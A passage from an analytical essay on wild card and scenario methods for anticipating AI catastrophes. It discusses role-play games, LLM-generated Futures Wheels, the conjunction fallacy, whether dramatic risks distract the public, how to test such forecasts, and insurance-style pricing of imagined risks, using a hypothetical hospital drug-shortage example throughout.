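A grid shows which conditions hold but not how people would react to them. This is partly why role-play appeals to researchers who think other methods leave out too much. Avin thinks participatory exercises such as workshops, scenarios and role-plays may be the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, provided they are realistic, draw on data and combine several disciplines. He contrasts them with expert surveys, which show what people think but not why. His review of methods led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act for governments and AI companies.

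Role-play might find pathways that no participant could have planned. In a game about the hospitals, the player acting for the regulator might withdraw the misleading recall notice by lunchtime, but the player for an AI vendor, worried about being sued, might keep the drug blocked until the company's lawyers replied. Both would be acting sensibly, and neither would have listed the resulting delay as a danger beforehand.

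The reported findings are more general. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues drew on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played over four years. They emphasised three concerns that were already familiar before the first game: the destabilising effect of AI races, the need for international cooperation and the difficulty of reconciling companies' interests with those of states.

More surprisingly, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that participants in RAND's 2024 war games made dramatically different policy recommendations depending on how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how much time they thought they had. This result could help an organiser improve the briefing for a wild card workshop, but it doesn't add to the list of pathways.

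Groups such as Convergence Analysis use scenario planning to compare strategies for reducing existential risk. They start with threat models, which are descriptions of how a catastrophe could happen, and ask which policies would work across several futures. Because the threat models are inputs, this process usually doesn't uncover any that were left out.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield tested European competition law against AI futures built from factors that could combine in 486 ways. To keep the work manageable, they examined most of the factors separately. That is reasonable for a legal analysis, but it can't reveal a danger that arises only when two conditions hold at once.

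### What has the field adopted?

In 2023, AI companies had little guidance on which of these methods to use. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, Delphi surveys and risk matrices (which rank risks by likelihood and consequence). They gave STPA the weakest of their three grades, "encouraged".

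Many of the earlier applications to AI that Koessler and Schuett found began with a catastrophe that people already feared. In 2017, for example, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees to analyse a takeover by a superintelligent system. Such a fault tree can uncover new causes of a takeover, but not catastrophes that don't involve one. Koessler and Schuett also mention an extensive but unstructured list of sources of existential risk that Daniel Kokotajlo and a co-author brainstormed in 2019. Such a list would be a useful baseline for a structured exercise, because anyone could count the sources that the exercise added.

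Companies and researchers have since taken up some of the techniques more than others. The MIT repository has made taxonomies much easier to use, and researchers have published several STPA studies of frontier AI since 2025. Scenario analysis has entered regulation through the EU's Code of Practice, but in a weaker role. Koessler and Schuett recommended writing scenarios to identify risks, whereas companies that sign the Code develop scenarios for risks they have already identified. These scenarios can add new risks only if the company goes back and revises its list.

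Sarma and colleagues found that the wider field was still immature in 2026. Their review for RAND is mainly about when AGI might arrive and covers scenario analysis only briefly. They say that forecasters have no resolved AGI predictions to learn from, that few outsiders have checked the influential models, and that the field draws on a narrow range of methods and disciplines. They recommend bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and others who might notice shared blind spots.

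They also report a dispute about detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which traces one path from current systems to self-improving AI. Supporters say the detail forces critics to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole, much as the outer consequences on a Futures Wheel are less likely than the inner ones. This objection is a reason not to treat such a story as a forecast, but it matters less when the aim is to cover more scenarios, because a story can expose a neglected mechanism even if most of its details turn out to be wrong.

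Most of the gaps the review identifies concern accuracy, but a set of accurate forecasts could still omit an important danger. One remedy that Sarma and colleagues propose, having independent teams construct scenarios in which the leading forecasts fail, would also help with omissions. It closely resembles writing down an assumption and negating it.

Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers saw no systematic bias in the models' errors, but they stayed alert to the possibility that different models had the same blind spots, which could also have led to omissions in the review.

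### Language models as scenario writers

Language models could greatly reduce the human effort needed to generate scenarios. People can tire after three rounds of a Futures Wheel or worry about what their boss will think, and language models avoid both problems. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) screened a range of foresight methods for use with AI assistance, and the Futures Wheel was among those that passed.

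*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant comparison. It covers four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that connects people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. For each use, six copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately filled in a Futures Wheel, each with a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. Another model then removed duplicates from their combined list of risks.

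People also filled in the wheel, working alone. Some had no help, while others could ask an AI system for suggestions.

| Who filled in the wheel | Distinct risks per use of AI |
|---|---|
| Six AI agents | 27 to 47 |
| Experts alone | 7 to 17 |
| Laypeople alone | 14 to 20 |
| Experts with AI help | 23 to 32 |
| Laypeople with AI help | 13 to 23 |

The agents' lists were the longest, and AI help made the experts' lists considerably longer. Some of that increase must have come from the AI system, because a button let people add its suggestions directly.

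Expert raters also considered 93% of the agents' risks systemic, meaning that they could affect society at large. For people working without AI, the share was usually between 12% and 43%. But the agents' instructions for the final round included a definition of a systemic consequence, which partly explains their higher share.

The number of distinct risks may be lower than the table shows. In one run that Fröhling and colleagues examined, the model that removed duplicates cut 27 risks to 25. Some of the remaining entries could still be variants by the safeguard test. For example, two of the toy's risks were the large-scale exploitation of children's data and lifelong profiling that begins in childhood. A ban on storing what children tell the toy would do much to prevent both.

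The team ran the whole procedure 30 times for each use, and the number of new risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs. The mix of topics hardly varied from run to run. Other evidence suggests that this reflects a shared limit rather than a nearly complete list. The team also tried GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and all three models almost entirely missed environmental consequences. Experts who later reviewed the toy's risks pointed out that millions of discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Because different models can share a gap like this, the capture-recapture formula would be unreliable on their lists.

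Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found even more repetition in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had a model generate 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. In Fröhling and colleagues' trials, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, though they were not necessarily more varied.

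The agents were better at naming bad outcomes than at explaining them. One risk they listed for the chatbot companion was "widespread social unrest and instability", which isn't a failure pathway because it doesn't explain how the chatbot would cause the unrest. Seven senior specialists reviewed the risks of the other three products and set some aside because they applied to any AI system or because the product could not plausibly have caused them.

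The specialists added 19 risks to the 85 on the agents' lists for those products. One was that a child might tell the toy that somebody was hurting them, and the information would never reach the school or the police. This risk has a clear chain of causes and an obvious safeguard. Others were a grey market in lethal drugs and local governments pushing vulnerable people towards assisted dying.

The specialists still found the agents' lists useful. One said that a few of the risks had never occurred to them in that form, and several liked not having to start from a blank page. The larger group of raters, however, leaned slightly towards disagreeing that the agents' risks were novel, with average scores from 2.64 to 2.99 out of 5 for the four products. Risks that people had suggested also scored low.

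These results only partly carry over to AI catastrophes. A griefbot is a single product with an identifiable user, and people can draw on their own grief when thinking about one. Nobody has experience of losing control of an advanced AI system. Models might have a greater advantage with that scenario, or they might repeat the many published stories about it.

### Can models pick the good scenarios?

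When scenarios are easy to generate, selection matters more, because a panel of specialists can't read thousands of them. The closest evidence on whether a model could select them comes from tests on research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

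With only 92 pairs, someone who tossed a coin for each would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20. The best model's 60% is at the edge of that range, and a score slightly below 50% would not show that a model's taste was worse than random. But neither test gives an organiser good reason to trust a model's ranking.

A weak selector would lose most of the good scenarios a generator produced. Suppose a model writes 1,000 distinct scenarios, 20 of which deserve serious study, and a selector chooses 100 for a panel to read. A random choice would keep two of the 20 on average. A selector that ranks a good scenario above a poor one 60% of the time would keep three or four, and one that does so 77% of the time would keep about eight, which is still fewer than half. The last two estimates assume that the selector's scores for good and poor scenarios follow bell curves of the same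 width.

Judging scenarios may be harder than judging proposals. An expert can compare a proposal with earlier research that succeeded or failed, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare a scenario with. But a scenario consists of steps, and people or models can check some of them separately. In the misread recall scenario, a model could look up how many hospitals use agents built on the same underlying model, and a pharmacist could say how long the antibiotics would last. An organiser could use models for checks like these, which don't require good taste, and leave the final choice to people.

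## Do wild card exercises drift into sensationalism?

People like a good story, so leaving the final choice of scenarios to them risks sensationalism. Critics say wild card exercises favour exciting scenarios over likely or useful ones.

A wild card exercise could drift into sensationalism in several steps. The exercise rewards surprise, so participants offer their strangest ideas. A writer turns the chosen idea into a story, which needs characters, conflict and an ending. The details that make the story vivid also make the event seem more likely, although each added detail makes it less likely. Officials then give the vivid scenario their money and attention, and neglect duller ones. Psychologists have good experimental evidence for the effect of added details, but the evidence for the other steps is mostly examples. A large set of experiments found no consistent sign that dramatic AI risks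 distract the public from present harms.

### A better story about a less likely event

The hospital planners could run into this problem with their own scenario. Each row of the table adds a detail to the scenario in the row above. The percentages are invented.

| What happens in the next five years | Chance |
|---|---|
| An AI ordering error leaves the region short of an essential medicine | 10% |
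| The error is a misread recall notice | 2% |
| The notice concerns a common antibiotic | 1% |
| The manufacturer's agent also misreads the notice and cuts production | 0.2% |

The full story is fifty times less likely than the bare event in the first row, but a reader may well find it the most convincing because it is the only version that explains why the shortage would keep getting worse.

The conjunction fallacy is rating a detailed event as more probable than a broader event that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.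 The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

The same thing happened when 245 Canadian students estimated the chance of a disaster in 1983. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

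In defence of the forecasters who read about Poland, reading about an invasion may have alerted them to a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. In that case the scenario improved their thinking, as a wild card should. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version.

This defence doesn't work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. Misreading the second question as asking what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack doesn't seem to explain the error, because other students who were asked that question gave an average of 59%, well above the 45% average from the students who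 made the error.

A cause or motive can be particularly persuasive. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind immediately. Scenario writers look for explanations with these qualities.

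It is better to keep the details, since nobody can prevent a catastrophe without knowing how it might happen, and to ask about the story's probability separately. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, instead of what percentage, the share who made the error fell from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The hospital planners could ask how many of 100 similar regions would have any shortage caused by AI, and then how many would have one caused by a misread recall. They should ask both questions before anyone reads the story.

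People can also underestimate a danger when they judge it by its best story. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who reason from scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps above an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose there are ten independent ways for the hospitals to run out of medicine, each with a 2% chance. The chance of at least one is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A team with one excellent story might estimate 5%, which is more than the story's 2% chance but far less than the 18% chance of running out.

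Imagining an event can by itself make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. Also asking students to explain the imagined result made no difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who had imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

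Other researchers extended this work to personal events. According to Szpunar and Schacter (2012), people who imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease later thought that similar events were more likely to happen to them. None of these experiments involved experts or catastrophes. Still, a team that spends a day working through one scenario will probably come to think it more likely, whether or not that is justified. If the team had wrongly dismissed the scenario beforehand, this may bring its estimate closer to the truth.

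### Fiction in security policy

Scenarios can do more damage when governments act on them. In the Brookings Institution paper *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) examine how security officials use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. They think such scenarios can be useful but are easy to misuse.

Montgomery and Nelson start with the weaknesses of ordinary risk analysis, in which officials list possible outcomes and estimate the probability and impact of each. Officials tend to round very small probabilities down to zero. Before 11 September 2001, for example, US agencies didn't act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they thought the plot highly unlikely. The sociologist Lee Clarke's alternative, "possibilistic thinking", sets probabilities aside and concentrates on what an event would do. This leads officials to consider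 unlikely events, but they still form their own impressions of how likely those events are. Montgomery and Nelson warn that officials may fix on one scenario, treat a frightening possibility as a probability, or let a few exotic scenarios displace many ordinary ones.

In their most worrying example, they draw on Nancy Kanwisher's work to report that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. The hospitals could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If the planners thought only about hackers, they might make the agents' orders so hard to change that a pharmacist who noticed the misread recall couldn't correct it.

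Fiction has also caught the attention of US presidents, but these cases don't show that it leads to bad policy. Ronald Reagan asked about the security of America's nuclear command system after watching *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a war. Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller with a biologically implausible premise. Both men had good reasons to worry about these subjects apart from the fiction. Reagan also watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, but Montgomery and Nelson acknowledge that a Pentagon briefing and his reading of the Bible had already made him receptive to its message.

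They also criticise the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity in the process. They consider it extraordinarily implausible and say it crowds out more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. They don't measure this effect, and their alternative is almost as dramatic.

Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, is their example of fiction used well. It revealed that hospitals couldn't take in a sudden surge of patients, that state and federal authorities would clash, and that governments needed to involve civilians in the response. The scenario was dramatic, but the exercise was still valuable because its lessons would also apply to an outbreak of a different disease with no attacker.

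Montgomery and Nelson recommend that officials commission a varied set of scenarios, including commonplace ones, and consider existing threats alongside the invented ones. They also advise writers to consult people who know the technology and to say which ideas come from fiction. This advice would help organizers choose subjects, but a varied set of scenarios can still include exaggerated ones.

### Invisibility spray and a lottery of death

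Some of iKNOW's wild cards do seem to drift into sensationalism. In one, shops sell a spray that makes things invisible. In another, people become addicted to machines that control their dreams, and the population falls because nobody has time to date. In a third, a US political party tries to reduce the population with a lottery whose winners live without worries for a while and then die by injection.

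The spray card presents a striking invention but no failure pathway, which is a bigger problem than the spray being far-fetched. The card mentions "strong implications for security and the military" without specifying who would be harmed or how, so an official who read it would have no specific harm to prevent.

The other two cards contain value judgements. In the dream card, the users' euphoria is "false" and they neglect reality, although many people would question whether a pleasant dream is a worse way to spend an evening than watching television. In the lottery card, the deaths make the survivors more prosperous, as if this were an established fact about population.

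Hauptman and Steinmüller, who reproduce these cards, recognize this danger. They say that foresight should state its values openly, whereas fiction can leave them implicit. They also warn that writers tend to invent more than a scenario needs, and that the excess distracts the reader. The FESTOS team considered the title "To Dust and Ashes" for its scenario about objects that fall to pieces, but rejected it as overwrought and used "At the flea market" instead.

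These three cards are weak evidence about iKNOW as a whole, because Hauptman and Steinmüller chose them for their "science fiction flavour". The printed lists, which have five cards about algae fuel and none about a human pandemic, are better evidence, but they don't show why the team chose those subjects. To measure drift directly, someone could ask people to rate how dramatic and how likely the first and final versions of the same cards are, without telling them which version is which.

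### Boring apocalypses and unsexy risks

If dramatic scenarios receive too much attention, slow and dull ones may receive too little. Three legal scholars, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 paper, argue that research on human extinction concentrates on spectacular single causes. Civilisations have often collapsed slowly, through several problems that made one another worse. To bring these into view, they borrow a formula from disaster research:

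existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, such as badly built houses. Exposure is how much the two meet, such as the number of those houses in an earthquake zone. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is useful as a reminder that a small hazard can cause a disaster when the other two are large. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable.

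In the misread recall, the hazard is one confusing notice. The vulnerability is that all the agents share a model and will misread the notice together, and the exposure is the number of hospitals that order through them. A team that listed only hazards would probably leave out the notice because it looks trivial. The planners can't stop regulators from writing confusing notices, but they can reduce the vulnerability and the exposure.

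Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by where they come from. Some are inherent in being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from a failure to act, from careless action or from a deliberate choice. Their examples include the lack of alternative food sources for a volcanic winter, the same security flaw in computer chips around the world, and software holes that intelligence agencies leave open for their own use. A wild card team could use these categories as prompts to consider institutions and infrastructure as well as inventions.

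They think the focus on superintelligence has drawn attention away from less direct ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Job losses, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might together create so much distrust that countries could no longer cooperate against other threats, including pandemics and climate change. This is close to the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh later described.

In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Karin Kuhlemann (2019), a lawyer then completing a doctorate at University College London, called the neglected dangers "unsexy". Kuhlemann said that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people ignore unsexy ones, play them down or describe them as something else. *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* describes sexy risks as neat and centred on a technology, and unsexy ones as gradual, caused by people's behaviour and difficult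 to study.

Kuhlemann's main example in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018) is overpopulation, which she calls the most unsexy risk of all. Many people would dispute this choice, since birth rates have fallen across most of the world. Dullness, like low credibility in Markley's scheme, is not evidence that a danger is real. The wild card format can also sensationalize a dull subject, as when iKNOW turned overpopulation into the death lottery.

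Some AI experts share the concern about drama. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the biggest misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harms to society. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence makes for vivid stories that are easy to discuss, but is not necessarily the greatest risk.

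These are arguments and opinions, and nobody has shown that dull AI catastrophes are more likely than dramatic ones. A stronger argument is that wild card methods can disadvantage slow catastrophes even when a team isn't drawn to drama, because Petersen's definition and index both favour sudden events.

### Do dramatic AI risks distract the public?

The best-known complaint about dramatic AI scenarios is that they distract people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in this argument. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment than talk of existential risk, which some critics say drove it. The paper accepts that such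 talk could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down current harms.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on 10,800 people in three experiments in the first half of 2024. One had 3,000 Americans, another had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

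The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. In the middle column, the capability figures come from the first experiment, and the likelihood and impact figures come from the second.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
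| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. They fell only on the second experiment's question about impact, and that fall narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests (adjusted P = 0.051). There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

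The experiment in the first row modestly supports a different part of the charge. Reading a few headlines about an AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The experiment can't show whether they were wrong to think so, since some readers may have learned about a real danger from the headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said just after reading. Their result may not apply to ministries, because a person can worry about two things at once, but money a ministry spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but one that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

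The experiments also compared future catastrophes with present harms, whereas Liu and colleagues worry that dramatic catastrophes displace dull ones. To test their claim, researchers could have half of a group of officials read a vivid story about loss of control, then ask the whole group to divide a fixed budget among five AI pathways. If those who read the story gave less to the slow handover than the others did, the claim would have some direct support.

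### How plausible should a wild card be?

An obvious remedy for sensationalism is to require plausible scenarios. Montgomery and Nelson propose a "minimal rewrite of the future", adapted from guidelines for imagining alternative histories. Writers should avoid unrealistic assumptions about technology, such as machine-learning methods that don't exist or an imminent breakthrough in quantum computing, and remember that armies and companies adopt new systems slowly and imperfectly.

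The advice about adoption is sound and would improve many stories about AI. The rule about technology is harder to defend, because people have been poor judges of which assumptions about AI are heroic. In Todd's comparison, nearly all forecasters expected too little progress, and under this rule they would have rejected assumptions that came true within two years.

Hauptman and Steinmüller object more generally that a demand for plausibility often means only that a scenario must match people's shared images of the future and their prejudices. Ilmola and Rovenskaya similarly urged planners to demand less plausibility. The officers who refused to play Ridgway's Pearl Harbor game in 1940 also thought they were insisting on plausibility. Montgomery and Nelson themselves acknowledge that planners may accept or reject scenarios based on their preconceptions.

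Much of this dispute comes from using "plausible" in two senses. A scenario can be plausible because it fits what people expect, or because each step follows from the one before. Wild cards are unexpected by definition, but they can still be plausible in the second sense. Hauptman and Steinmüller ask for this when they say that counter-intuitive ideas should be consistent and logically coherent. A team could therefore accept the invisibility spray as a premise but reject the card until somebody explained what would go wrong. The misread recall would pass, because a pharmacist and an engineer could check every step.

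Reviewers can help with this, but the editors and earlier participants whom Hauptman and Steinmüller recommend may have grown fond of the story. A pharmacist from another region would find it easier to call a scene silly. But outsiders may reject an idea just because it is unfamiliar, so the organisers should ask them to question the details but accept the premise.

For each detail, the reviewer can ask whether the harm would still happen without it. The reviewer could cut the night pharmacist from the hospitals' story but not the shared model, because the harm depends on it. Changing the antibiotic to any essential medicine would keep the chain of causes intact and, on the planners' invented figures, raise the chance of the event from 1% to 2%.

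## Can a wild card be tested, priced or used in planning?

Even after careful review and trimming, a wild card story's central claim is that something could happen. Critics object that nobody can show such a claim to be wrong. If they are right, a team can write whatever it likes, and the organisation paying for the exercise can't tell good work from bad.

### What "could happen" rules out

The claim "a misread recall could leave the region without antibiotics" would be confirmed by a single such shortage, but no number of years without one would refute it, because an event can be possible and still not happen in that time.

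A wild card is still hard to test after it has been given a probability. The planners invented a figure of 2% in five years, or about 0.4% a year, for a shortage caused by a misread recall. At that rate, there is an 82% chance of fifty years in a row without such a shortage. It would take about 750 years without one for the run to be surprising, with less than a 5% chance of happening.

Watching 750 similar regions for one year would provide as much evidence, but only if their risks were independent. Agents running on the same model will probably misread the same notice on the same day, so a year without an incident in all 750 regions may provide little more evidence than a year without one in a single region.

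The charge is therefore correct about the bare claim. But a failure pathway also includes claims about how the harm would happen, and people can check many of those within months.

The planners could start by testing the causal steps. They could send the purchasing agents 300 realistic notices about single batches and count how often an agent blocks the whole drug. If none does, the error rate for such notices is probably below 1%. They could also ask the manufacturer what happens when orders collapse. If someone always calls the customers before cutting production, that part of the story is wrong, at least until the manufacturer changes its procedures.

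A writer who wants to keep a scenario can replace each step that fails with a new one. To guard against this, planners should write down before testing which results would make them drop the card.

They can also put dates on the signals they already watch. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2028 agents on a single model will place more than half of the region's medicine orders. Suppose they think this would happen in 80% of futures that lead to the shortage and in 40% of the others. The odds of the shortage then double if the prediction comes true (80% ÷ 40%) and fall to a third if it doesn't (20% ÷ 60%).

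Sarma and colleagues suggest indicators for AI more generally. They say planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. But they are wary of trip wires that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also argue about what a threshold means once a system has crossed it.

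An automatic rule still makes sense when the response is cheap and reversible, such as choosing a different vendor for the next hospital contract. But a government considering a ban on a model should treat the indicator as a reason to meet and decide.

Probability estimates can be tested across many wild cards. A single event can't refute a 2% forecast, whether or not it happens. But if a team gives 200 unrelated cards a 2% chance each over five years, it should expect about four to happen. If fifteen happen, its estimates were much too low. If none happens, they were probably too high, because accurate estimates would give that result less than 2% of the time.

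A good score on such cards would be only modest evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters who do well on short-term, well-defined questions may do badly on distant, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from failed past predictions.

Forecasts can also change what happens. If the hospitals read about the recall and bring in a second model, they may prevent the shortage, and the card will look like a false alarm. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give different probabilities depending on what people do. The planners could give one probability of a shortage with a second model and another without it, then compare their hospitals with those in regions that made no change.

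The claim that a wild card method finds more pathways than brainstorming can also be tested. A trial that randomly assigns teams to one method or the other could refute it, even if none of the pathways ever occurred. The objection that wild cards can't be falsified applies most strongly to cards like the invisibility spray, which have no causal steps, date or probability.

### Stories for underwriters

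In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a regular process in which one group writes detailed stories about AI catastrophes and another estimates how likely and how costly each would be. They want to involve insurers, because insurers have to price events that may never happen. The aim is to estimate the total risk better, whether or not anyone sells insurance against it.

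They start by contrasting AI with more familiar risks. Regulators reviewing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and what it costs to treat. With advanced AI, analysts can't even list everything that might go wrong. They are also subject to what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

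Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Over time, an event can move only towards the observed group. If every possible event has some chance of happening, people will eventually observe them all, but only after the harm has occurred. The stories are meant to help people imagine events in the third group sooner.

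The process has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a story about one catastrophe.
2. A community of underwriters estimates the probability of the event and the losses if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events into one measure of risk.
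5. It publishes the story and the revised measure.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats from the second step.

Each story has to specify the actors (people, machines or nature), what they do, in what order and in what circumstances. Carpenter and colleagues also want each story to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe, because that is where someone could intervene. A story that meets these requirements describes a failure pathway in enough detail for an underwriter to work on.

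The United States already does part of this for terrorism. Every year since 2017, officials have sent insurers a description of an imaginary attack and asked what it would cost them, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The scenario is new each time, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Insurers projected losses of about $14.6 billion, nearly 90% of them from the cyber attack. A planner who considered only damage to buildings would have missed most of the cost. The exercise did not require anyone to estimate how likely the attack was.

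The precedent is also limited because the question covers losses but not probability. The U.S. Department of the Treasury does report probabilities from a separate computer model of cyber attacks. In one ransomware exercise, the estimated combined losses for 23 small insurers were $51.6 million in a one-in-twenty-year case and more than $1.7 billion in a one-in-a-thousand-year case. Ransomware is a familiar crime with many past victims, while there is no such record for a regional drug shortage caused by purchasing agents.

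### Why the writers shouldn't set the price

In the terrorism exercise, officials write the scenario and insurers estimate the losses. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep this separation for AI so that underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low probability. A writer who has spent weeks on a story will find that hard, especially since the conjunction experiments found that added detail can make an event seem more likely.

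Their main concern is a "red line event", whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would ban or delay an AI system because of it. Separating the writers from the underwriters prevents an unnecessary ban when anxious writers exaggerate a story but calm underwriters give it a low probability. It doesn't help if both groups are anxious. False alarms are also more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance one extreme figure.

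Separation may not be enough, because the underwriters still read the story. The agency could give half of them the full story and the other half a plain list of causal steps. If those who read the full story gave much higher probabilities, the agency would know the writing was influencing the price.

Complete separation would also keep underwriters from learning details that only the writers know. For example, an underwriter may need to know whether the hospitals' agents can cancel an order that has already left the warehouse. The underwriters could send factual questions in writing, as long as the writers don't see any estimates until all of them are final.

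### Adding up the losses

The basic model comes from insurance mathematics:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here t is the length of time, such as ten years, and X(t) is the total loss from catastrophes in that time. N(t) is the number of catastrophes, which is random. Z₁ is the loss from the first, Z₂ the loss from the second, and so on. If there are no catastrophes, the total is zero.

In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per year. Their losses average ξ (xi) and are independent of one another and of the number of events. The expected total loss over t years is then λ × ξ × t. An event that happens once in fifty years on average and costs $100 million has an expected cost of $2 million a year.

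Carpenter and colleagues' "process-knowable risk estimator" adds up λ × ξ for every kind of event that has been observed or imagined. It leaves out events that nobody has imagined, since nobody can estimate their λ or ξ.

They compare this with the estimate of an "unspeculative analyst", who sees the observed events but notices each imagined risk only with probability π. The analyst's average error, relative to the full estimate, is

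(π − 1) × λ × ξ

for each imagined risk. An analyst who relies entirely on history has a π of zero and misses the whole of λ × ξ.

For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer outage disrupts ordering at the thirty hospitals once every five years and costs $10 million each time. The planners then add the misread recall, which has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would cost $500 million.

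| Event | Average number a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage (observed) | 0.2 | $10 million | $2 million |
| Misread recall (imagined) | 0.004 | $500 million | $2 million |
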